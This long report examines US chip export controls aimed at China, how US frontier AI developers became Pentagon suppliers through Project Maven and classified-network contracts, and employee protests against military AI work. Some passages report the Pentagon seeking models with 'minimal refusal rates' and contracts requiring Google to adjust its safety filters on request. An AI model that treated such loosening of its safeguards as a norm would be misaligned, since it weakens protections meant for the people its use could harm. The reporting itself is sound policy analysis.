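McFaul and Bresnick's argument combines two aims that require different evidence. One is to keep chips and AI products from the PLA. The other is to slow Chinese AI as a whole, on the theory that the PLA will then have worse commercial models to choose from.

The sixteen H100s and the 600,000 H200s show how much these aims differ in scale. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for training Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Working together at 40% of their peak speed, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could do that in about three and a half weeks. Sixteen H100s would take about 2,500 years, but they are more than enough to run the two models the laboratory wanted.

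This makes the first aim very hard to achieve. Military demand is too small for a limit on total sales to constrain it. If 1 percent of the chips in Hong Kong were diverted to the PLA after entering the mainland, they could fill 375 requests for sixteen chips each. The PLA's disclosed AI contracts over two years were worth less than a quarter of Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales to China in three months of 2026.

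Blacklisting suppliers has not solved the problem either. Most of the PLA suppliers in the Georgetown award data were under no US sanctions. Commerce could blacklist them, but most winners got only one contract, and the private ones tend to be small. The PLA could replace one of these more quickly than US officials could assemble a case against it. A listing should do more harm to a specialised manufacturer that needs foreign parts. The drone maker JOUAV is on the Section 1260H list, but being unable to sell to the Pentagon gives it little reason to stop selling to the PLA.

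There is better evidence that the restrictions achieve their second aim. The American lead in computing power and DeepSeek's return to Nvidia chips for training suggest that Chinese developers would train larger models, or train them sooner, if they could buy chips freely. The size of the effect is uncertain because Chinese developers also have less money and can close part of the gap through distillation. Beijing's refusal of the H200s makes the effect harder still to estimate, since some of the shortage since January has been its own choice.

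The latest US rule is clearly about the second aim. Chinese companies had been getting around the chip ban by renting computing power in other countries, and Commerce had once advised that renting out computing power was not an export. On 19 November 2026, Commerce began requiring a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere if the centre gives Chinese companies access to computing power above a set limit. The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so a customer renting sixteen chips would be far below it. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and the rule also covers training models on a Chinese company's behalf, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

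This rule, the one behind Z.ai's reported delays, could hurt Chinese developers more than the older rules did, but it may not survive in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because Commerce doubted that it already had the power to restrict it.

McFaul and Bresnick think that slowing Chinese developers also weakens the PLA, because the best Chinese models come from commercial developers and the PLA is adopting them. That is reasonable over several years. In the short run, a delay of a few months at DeepSeek would matter little to a unit still working out how to use last year's model. The PLA's unreliable networks and thin testing are also not caused by a shortage of training chips.

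### Do the restrictions push companies towards the state?

Critics argue that US restrictions strengthen the military ties they are meant to punish. A company that loses American suppliers, investors and customers has to replace them at home, where the state is often the largest source of money. It also has less to lose by working for the PLA.

Chipmaking offers the best evidence that US restrictions can increase support for Chinese firms at home. *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (Asianet Newsable, 2025) reports that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to under 8% in the first nine months of 2025, and that Beijing gave domestic chipmakers money and incentives because it expected supplies to be cut off. Controls gave companies like Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Z.ai's history also fits the argument, since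 it took money from three city governments within about two months of being added to the Entity List.

But Z.ai had state-backed investors before the United States blacklisted it, and other Chinese developers that were not on the list also took state money. Qihoo 360 gave up its New York stock listing years before it was blacklisted. Most of the private PLA suppliers in the Georgetown data were founded before the 2022 chip controls, and military-civil fusion became a national strategy well before any of the measures described here. Beijing's treatment of the H200 also fits poorly with the critics' argument. When Washington loosened its controls, Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their own government held them back.

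The lawsuits suggest that some listed companies still want American business. WuXi earned about 70% of its revenue from US customers last year. Alibaba, DJI and Hesai have all paid to challenge their listings in American courts, which they would have little reason to do if they were content to rely on state support.

The objection is therefore fairly convincing for chipmakers and much weaker for AI developers. Even for chipmakers, the evidence is of greater dependence on the state and domestic buyers, not of sales to the PLA. There is no well-documented case of a company turning to military work after losing its American customers, which would be much stronger evidence.

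## How did US AI firms become military suppliers?

Most US frontier developers became military suppliers between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI banned military use of its models until January 2024. A little over two years later, it was replacing Anthropic on the Pentagon's classified networks.

During the Cold War, the Pentagon was one of the computer industry's most important customers. IBM built the computers for an air-defence network in the 1950s, missile programmes bought many of the first integrated circuits, and DARPA paid for early AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford. As the civilian market grew, technology companies needed the military less, and many found its purchasing too slow to be worthwhile. In 2015 Ash Carter, then secretary of defense, opened an office in Silicon Valley, which later became the Defense Innovation Unit, to win them back.

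### Project Maven

Project Maven began because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set it up on 26 April 2017 with a memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Its initial funding was $70 million, according to an encyclopedia article, *Project Maven*.

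The team started with 38 classes of objects that mattered in the fight against Islamic State, according to the Department of Defense. People drew boxes around objects such as vehicles in thousands of video frames. A model learned from those frames to draw the boxes itself, and analysts then checked its output. US forces were using the software against Islamic State by the end of the year.

Google supplied machine-learning software and engineering help for Maven as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, which dealt with the Pentagon directly. According to leaked emails, the initial work was worth about $15 million, a small sum for Google, though its managers hoped for much more. Google's role became public in 2018, and the company chose not to renew the contract after employees protested.

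Palantir, a data-analysis company with a long history of intelligence work, then became Maven's main industry partner. Its part of the project grew into the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how someone uses the system to carry out a strike. The user sees one map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other feeds. Image-recognition models put yellow boxes around possible targets. When the user picks one, the software compares the aircraft or weapons that could hit it by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program.

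The best published evidence of how much staff Maven saves comes from exercises in 2023–24. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Matching that team's speed in an exercise does not prove that the targets would be correct in a war. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS claims that language models make targeting another five times faster, but no public measurement supports this.

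In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year Maven contract without competition. The contract's ceiling, the most the Pentagon could spend under it, was $480 million, though actual spending could be much lower. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million because it expected more demand, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). The contract database HigherGov lists the new ceiling as $1.275 billion.

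Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. The request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for managing battles.

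### How the companies changed their rules

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words. The revised policy still prohibited using OpenAI's models to develop weapons or harm people. The company said it wanted to allow some national-security work, such as a DARPA project on cybersecurity.

Anthropic made exceptions to its policy that June to let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. In November it joined Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies.

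Meta also opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024. Its licence had banned military use, but Reuters had just reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Because Llama is open-weight, Meta could not have stopped them. The ban had mainly constrained American contractors, who risked legal action if they broke it.

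In December OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a young American arms maker, to improve defences against drones. Two months later, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

Palantir and Anduril already had military customers, staff with security clearances and software that worked on military systems, so AI developers could supply the Pentagon through them without first learning how to sell to it. Chinese contractors play a similar role when they install DeepSeek for the PLA, except that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to work with the US contractors.

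These changes came before there was much military work to do. According to Fortune (2024), most of the US military's generative AI projects in November 2024 still seemed to be small or experimental, and much of the work was mundane, such as sorting data.

### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "impact level". Level 6 is for secret information, and officials use Level 7 for even more sensitive material. Systems at both levels are cut off from the public internet, so an analyst using one cannot log in to ChatGPT.

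The developer delivers a copy of the model to a data centre that the government has cleared for classified work. A large cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft usually runs the data centre. Security officials inspect the installation and authorise its use. Other software, such as Palantir's, then connects the model to intelligence files and passes analysts' questions to it.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in 2026 that this took so much work that he could not easily switch to another model when the department fell out with Anthropic. Claude had been the first frontier model on these networks and was the only one in Maven.

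An analyst's questions and the model's answers stay on the classified network, where the developer's staff cannot read them without security clearance. To check for misuse, the developer therefore needs cleared employees or its own monitoring software inside the network. OpenAI says that its cleared engineers work with the Pentagon and that its safeguards stay in place.

OpenAI's contract amendment of 27 February 2026 lets its engineers work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. The Intercept obtained the amendment through a lawsuit and describes it in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The government blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight", so outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI's engineers may see.

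Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer may see very little of how the military uses its models. Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the US military had used Claude in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know.

A developer can train a new version of its model but needs the host and the government to install it on a classified network. The military controls the data and software around the model and can write standing instructions for it, but it normally cannot retrain a closed model. The Pentagon can retrain an open-weight model itself, which is one attraction of Nvidia's Nemotron models.

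The Pentagon has also tried to get a closed model that refuses fewer requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that one version of OpenAI's contract called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the statement within hours. OpenAI may well be right, but the document is still good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted.

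### The contracts of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence and combat. The Pentagon used "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from many of its normal purchasing rules. The government does not have to list these agreements in its public spending database, according to the journalist Jack Poulson.

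The contracts involved sharing information and advice as well as selling software. The Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions, threats and AI plans, and give them test data. The companies would forecast what their next models could do, advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy and join it in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. One stated aim was to refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

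A developer that advises a customer on how much AI to adopt stands to gain if the customer adopts more. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, raised a similar objection about risk, telling The Intercept that companies should not be the ones to report the dangers of their own products.

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. The site first offered Google's Gemini. It added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

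GenAI.mil is still more limited than the commercial products. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to an inbox or build agents with it, though the Pentagon had been training sailors in Hawaii to build agents that July.

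Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. He wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release. He also told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days. This wording, also known as the "all lawful purposes" clause, makes the law the only limit on what the military may do with a model.

An "all lawful purposes" clause matters most where the law is looser than a developer's usage policy. For example, US agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A developer might forbid the use of its model to track people with such data, but the clause would let the Pentagon do so if its lawyers considered it legal.

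Anthropic refused to accept the clause without exceptions, and the Pentagon cut the company off. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks at the end of February.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with seven companies: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. It later added Oracle, according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*.

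Of the eight companies, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX have their own frontier models, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are mainly useful for their secure data centres. Nvidia and Reflection offer an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. Reflection had not yet released a model when it signed, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

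The agreements cover Levels 6 and 7 and allow "lawful operational use", according to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026). The Pentagon has not published the prices or full terms. *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (Newsmax, 2026) cites a source who said one company's agreement called for respect for constitutional rights and for human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously.

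Such terms may add little, because the military already has to obey the Constitution and Pentagon policy calls for human judgement over the use of force. If the Pentagon changed its policy, a contract term could still help a developer, but only if the developer learned of a breach and was willing to enforce the term.

**Changes since May.** By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). In September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, including everything in Maven, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both, though he had a motive to say so because he was the official who replaced Claude. Anthropic was still excluded from military contracts in late November,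 according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

### How much does the Pentagon's money matter?

The Pentagon's contracts make up a very small share of a frontier developer's revenue. In February 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, according to Particle News. Its Pentagon contract runs for two years, and the full $200 million, spread evenly, would be about 0.7% of revenue at that rate.

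Anthropic's growth soon made the share smaller. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, the company took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $68 billion a year. At that rate, even $200 million in one year would be 0.3% of the total.

Actual payments were probably far below the ceiling. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million when it announced OpenAI's award. Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that government contracts made up less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. If that refers to 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion, all its government customers together paid less than $46 million.

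The threat of losing a contract therefore gives the Pentagon little leverage over Anthropic. Palantir is much more exposed, because the US government provided about two-fifths of its revenue in 2025. The full Maven ceiling, spread over five years, would come to $255 million a year, or nearly 6% of Palantir's 2025 revenue.

The calculation leaves out the damage the government can do to a developer's other business. Hegseth declared that no Pentagon contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, are both Pentagon contractors. This threat was far more serious than losing $200 million, though the Pentagon later applied a narrower rule that makes contractors remove Claude from their military work.

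In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models for 18 days, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers to make sure it complied. The company claims that its exclusion from military work has cost it billions of dollars in missed business, though no court has confirmed the amount. Its revenue grew several times over during the same months, but nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the dispute.

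The money was small, so the companies probably had other reasons to sign. Some executives believe that democracies need better military AI than China has. A supplier also learns what the military wants, can make its case in Washington, and stays on good terms with officials who decide on chip exports and AI rules. A company that wants these benefits may accept the Pentagon's demands even if losing the contract would barely affect its revenue.

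The Pentagon also depended on Anthropic. Moving most of its classified work off Claude took about six months, during a war in which its main targeting software ran on the model. With several models to choose from, the Pentagon will find the next supplier easier to replace, and that supplier will have less leverage to negotiate limits on use. Replacing Palantir would probably be much harder, because tens of thousands of people use its software every day.

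### Is this an American version of military-civil fusion?

The US and Chinese governments both decided that their usual arms makers could not supply the best AI, set up special offices to find civilian technology, and loosened their purchasing rules for companies new to military work. Both also distrust foreign money, though an American company with foreign investors can often get a security clearance by giving those investors no say in its classified business.

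On the public record, the United States has drawn its frontier developers into military work more directly than China has. OpenAI and Google have contracts with the Pentagon, and OpenAI's engineers can work at the Pentagon's operational headquarters. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four current or former technology executives as reserve lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's product chief and Meta's technology chief. DeepSeek and Alibaba appear in the PLA's procurement records mostly as the names of models that others install.

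The American sums also look larger. Palantir's Maven ceiling alone is more than twice the value of all the PLA's disclosed AI contracts for 2023 and 2024. This compares a spending limit with published prices, so it cannot show that the Pentagon spends more on AI overall. Still, these contracts make it hard to argue that only China brings civilian AI companies into its military.

The first argument against comparing the US system with China's is that the US has less central direction. The Pentagon's AI programme is mostly a set of contracts, and no American body coordinates the whole economy for defence, as Xi's commission is supposed to do in China. The difference is smaller in practice, since the PLA also relies on tenders to attract private firms.

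The US and China also differ in their degree of secrecy. The US government kept the 2025 contracts out of its public database and blacked out much of what it released. Even so, a small news organisation obtained more than 400 pages by suing the Pentagon, which no Chinese journalist could expect to do with the PLA.

The strongest argument against the comparison is that an American developer can refuse the military's terms and stay in business. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms, lost its military work and sued the government twice, with mixed results. It kept selling Claude to civilian agencies, and a new agreement in October gave them a 40% discount, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. In November it raised $81.3 billion on the stock market. Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group's listing ten days after Jack Ma criticised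 them. The cases are not exact parallels, because Ma had not refused any military work, but a Chinese developer considering defying the PLA would probably remember what happened to him.

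## What has employee protest changed, from Project Maven to now?

Employee protest pushed Google out of Project Maven in 2018 and kept it away from weapons work for several years. But protest has not kept the Pentagon from getting the AI it wanted, and in 2026 it failed to stop Google from signing a much broader deal. Anthropic did turn down the Pentagon's terms, but its management made that decision.

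### How Google left Project Maven

Google signed its Maven contract in September 2017, and few of its staff seem to have known about it at first. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. Many engineers feared that the military would use the software to choose people to kill. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, thought the company would cross a significant line if it could do such work without internal dissent. The news site Gizmodo made the project public in March 2018, according to Gray's *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018).

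By early April more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a protest letter, and the number later passed 4,000. They wanted the company to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* also quotes their warning that the project would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent".

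Google described its Project Maven work as "non-offensive". A spokesman said most people had signed the protest letter before the company could explain the work, according to the New York Times report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Roughly 900 more people signed after the explanation. Outside researchers published a letter of support, and one of them, the philosopher Peter Asaro, noted in May that more than a dozen employees had resigned.

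On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that there would be "no follow-on" when the 18-month contract ended in March 2019, according to The Washington Times (2018). The signers had asked for the contract to be cancelled, but it ran for nine more months. In response to the news, a Pentagon spokeswoman told Reuters that the department valued its relationships with all the companies on Maven, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*.

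A week later Google published its AI principles, which ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violates international norms. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who had signed the researchers' letter, pointed out in casilli.fr's *An open letter* (2018) that Google said it would still work with the military. The words "principal purpose" were also loose enough that Google could have argued that Maven's software was mainly for labelling objects in video, and that somebody else decided whether to shoot.

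In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles, and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the job. The principles may have decided the matter, or Google may have expected to lose and used them as a respectable reason to leave.

### What lasted after 2018

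Maven continued without Google and became the Pentagon's main targeting software, led by Palantir. Google was absent from the Pentagon's big cloud contracts for about four years. The Pentagon cancelled its JEDI contract in 2021, and in December 2022 it divided the replacement, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

Google removed its weapons pledge and its limit on surveillance on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) reports that Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, and that Hassabis has told staff the principles have not changed. Turner, a research scientist who resigned over the Pentagon deal, objects that nobody can violate a rule that lets the company decide case by case. That seems right, because the 2018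 list, though narrow, let employees argue that a specific project was prohibited.

The protest's effect on Google's reputation at the Pentagon has outlasted the pledge. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven eight years earlier, and they worried that it might pull out again. Turner also mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract in 2026, apparently after an ethics review, so parts of the review process set up in 2018 may still work for projects that are obviously weapons.

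### Protests at Microsoft and Google, 2019–2025

In a February 2019 letter, Microsoft employees asked the company to give up a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset for the US Army, because the headset would help soldiers kill. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, refused, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Two years later the Army offered Microsoft a production contract worth up to $21.9 billion. Microsoft handed the programme to Anduril in 2025, after years of technical trouble unrelated to the letter.

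Google responded more harshly to protests over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which it and Amazon sell cloud and AI services to the Israeli government and military. In 2024 it fired 28 employees who had taken part, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026).

In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees (roughly 5% of the laboratory) asked its leaders to deny military customers access to its technology and to set up an internal body to enforce the ban. DeepMind's founders had sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition that its work not be used for military purposes. Google replied that it followed its AI principles and that Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, did not cover weapons, intelligence or other sensitive work. البوابة التقنية's *موظفو DeepMind يحتجون على عقود جوجل مع جهات عسكرية*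 (2024) relays that four employees told TIME they had received no meaningful answer.

Microsoft's staff had more success in 2025, helped by press reports. The group No Azure for Apartheid had petitioned and disrupted company events for more than a year, and Microsoft had dismissed several of its members. In August the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and in September cut off some cloud and AI services to the unit. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, credited the Guardian's reporting, not the protesters. The unit reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon, and Microsoft kept its other Israeli military contracts.

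### The letters and resignations of 2026

In February 2026, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic for keeping limits on Claude, staff at Google and OpenAI took Anthropic's side in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The letter asked their employers to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. It began with about 225 signers, most of them at Google, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly a thousand.

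OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that he shared Anthropic's limits. He proposed enforcing them partly by keeping OpenAI's models in data centres and off weapons, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). That same Friday, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned over domestic surveillance and autonomous killing, according to Fortune (2026).

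Altman later apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI told Fortune that OpenAI's contract seems to contain a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, though he had seen only part of the contract. Staff can claim some credit for the renegotiation, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT, and OpenAI was probably worried about losing subscribers too.

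**The campaign inside Google.** Turner tried a different method at Google. He thought that its managers had learned to withstand petitions and would not change course even if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, but that a few people the company could hardly replace might sway them. He appealed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its work on the Gemini models, who had signed a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a private petition to Dean. He also wrote a 25-page proposal to ban autonomous targeting without human control while allowing uses such as missile defence. Under the proposal, a review body would have advised on contracts, and Google would have told its AI staff each year about any advice it had overruled.

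Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic, which made some Pentagon officials warier of Google. Hassabis asked for an evaluation of the proposal, but Turner says the policy staff never gave him one. Senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not sign. This is Turner's account, and he cannot know everything Dean or Hassabis said in private.

On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse all classified work. The signers included over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’*. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon* reports that they wanted a complete refusal because Google cannot see what happens on a classified network, so it would have to trust the Pentagon to observe any narrower limit.

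News of the signed deal broke at about the same time. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Under the contract, the Pentagon "should not" use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Fortune that this wording is not binding. Google also has to adjust its safety filters if the government asks. On the published evidence, Google's staff got less from their employer than OpenAI's staff did, even though far more of them had protested.

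Several people then left Google. Turner resigned in June, as did a Google director who objected to the Pentagon contracts, according to Collins (2026) in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Dean had left by early August, but no public evidence shows that he left because of the deal. In October the researcher Andreas Kirsch resigned, saying that Google's oversight of military uses was not good enough, according to *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* (Financial Express, citing the BBC).

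Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids, left in the same month over contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. According to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), she had stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, by taking sick leave and holiday. She also published her employment contract, which barred her from criticising DeepMind for the rest of her life. DeepMind is now looking to change that clause for existing employees, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). Steinhorn sympathises with the protesters, but if she is right, one resignation achieved something that several petitions had not, although the change concerns employees' speech and not weapons.

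### The union campaign at DeepMind

DeepMind's London staff are trying to turn protest into a legal right to negotiate. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind backed a request for recognition. The result is weak evidence of what other staff think, since people who join a union usually want one. The members' demands include an end to Israeli and US military use of Google's AI, the return of the weapons pledge, an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

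Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks. The talks went badly, and according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, on 12 November to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot. DeepMind says it has acted in good faith throughout. As of 1 December, Steinhorn expected a vote soon among about 1,200 employees.

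Other changes are making it easier for unions to organise at Google. A new British law gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and in November Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

DeepMind says that even if the unions win, they may negotiate only about matters such as pay, hours and holiday. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) also notes that British law limits unions to working conditions. A demand that Google stop selling to the Pentagon is plainly not about working conditions. A demand for the right to refuse a project may have a better chance, because it concerns an employee's own duties. That right would not end a contract, but it would make the contract harder to carry out if enough skilled people used it.

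### Why some protests work

| Protest | Demand | Numbers | Management's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven (2018) | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | Over 4,000 signers, more than a dozen resignations | Defended the work, then gave way | Google let the contract lapse and made a weapons pledge |
| Microsoft, army headset (2019) | Cancel the contract | Over 250 signers | Refused | Microsoft won a much larger contract |
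| Google, Nimbus (2024) | End the contract with Israel | 28 dismissals | Dismissed protesters | The contract continued |
| DeepMind letter (2024) | Deny military customers access | About 200 signers | Pointed to its principles | Google dropped the weapons pledge nine months later |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200 (2025) | End all work for Israel's military | A petition, sit-ins, several dismissals | Investigated after press reports | Microsoft cut off some services to one unit |
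| Google and OpenAI joint letter (2026) | Refuse domestic surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 1,000 signers, one senior resignation at OpenAI | Altman agreed in principle | OpenAI signed, then renegotiated parts |
| Google, classified work (2026) | Refuse all of it | Over 600 signers, later about 1,000 | Defended military work | Google signed |
| DeepMind union (2026) | End military use and allow staff to refuse projects | 98% of voting union members | Declined recognition, agreed to talks | Unions have applied for a ballot |

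In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield reviewed six years of campaigns and attributed their successes to AI researchers' shared culture, which helped them agree on what to oppose, and to their bargaining power, which they had because many employers wanted to hire from a small pool of people. He thought the prospects for further organising were uncertain because both conditions could change.

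Employees have bargaining power because ignoring them can hurt the company. Some leave, and the company has to hire replacements and wait for them to learn the work. Others stay but put in less effort or turn down the project. Publicity does further harm if it puts off customers and recruits. The signers of the 2018 letter threatened Google with this when they mentioned its ability to compete for talent.

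The financial case in 2018 favoured the protesters. Google's initial Maven work was worth about $15 million. The resignations alone would have cost $12 million, assuming an illustrative $1 million to replace each of the dozen people who left. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports that Maven was part of Greene's plan to sell cloud services to the government, so Google was giving up more than the first contract. But that further business was uncertain and years away, and people were already leaving.

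The shared culture Belfield describes may have been less hostile to military work than the protests suggested. Georgetown's CSET surveyed 160 AI professionals at US companies in 2019 and found that only about a quarter had a negative view of working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, while the rest were positive or neutral. The sample was small, and the survey predates today's models and the war with Iran. Still, the result suggests that Google's protesters were an organised minority, which fits the signature counts. The number of employees who objected strongly enough to leave probably mattered more than the average opinion.

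### Has the leverage fallen?

A smaller share of Google's staff now signs protest letters. About 4,000 signed in 2018, nearly 5% of the roughly 85,000 people employed by its parent company, Alphabet, early that year. The 2026 letter eventually drew about a thousand signers, or about 0.5% of the roughly 190,000 people Alphabet employed in late 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the 2026 signers worked at DeepMind, which is much smaller than Alphabet as a whole and much more important to Gemini.

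Laura Nolan, an engineer who left Google over Maven, gave Fortune several reasons for the decline. Layoffs have made staff more careful, and companies want to spend their money on AI, which they think may replace engineers. Google also shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that people had used to organise in 2018. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some colleagues had not heard of the 2026 letter and that many did not know about the deal. Liguori says that staff are afraid of retaliation, which Google says its policies forbid.

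Automation probably affects some employees' leverage much more than others'. If a model can write most of an engineer's code, Google can lose that engineer more easily. Google still depends on the few people who decide what to try in the next version of Gemini, and losing them may do more damage as the models become more valuable. DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years, according to Steinhorn, and its personnel managers worry about people leaving. Some staff have therefore discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini but continue with other work.

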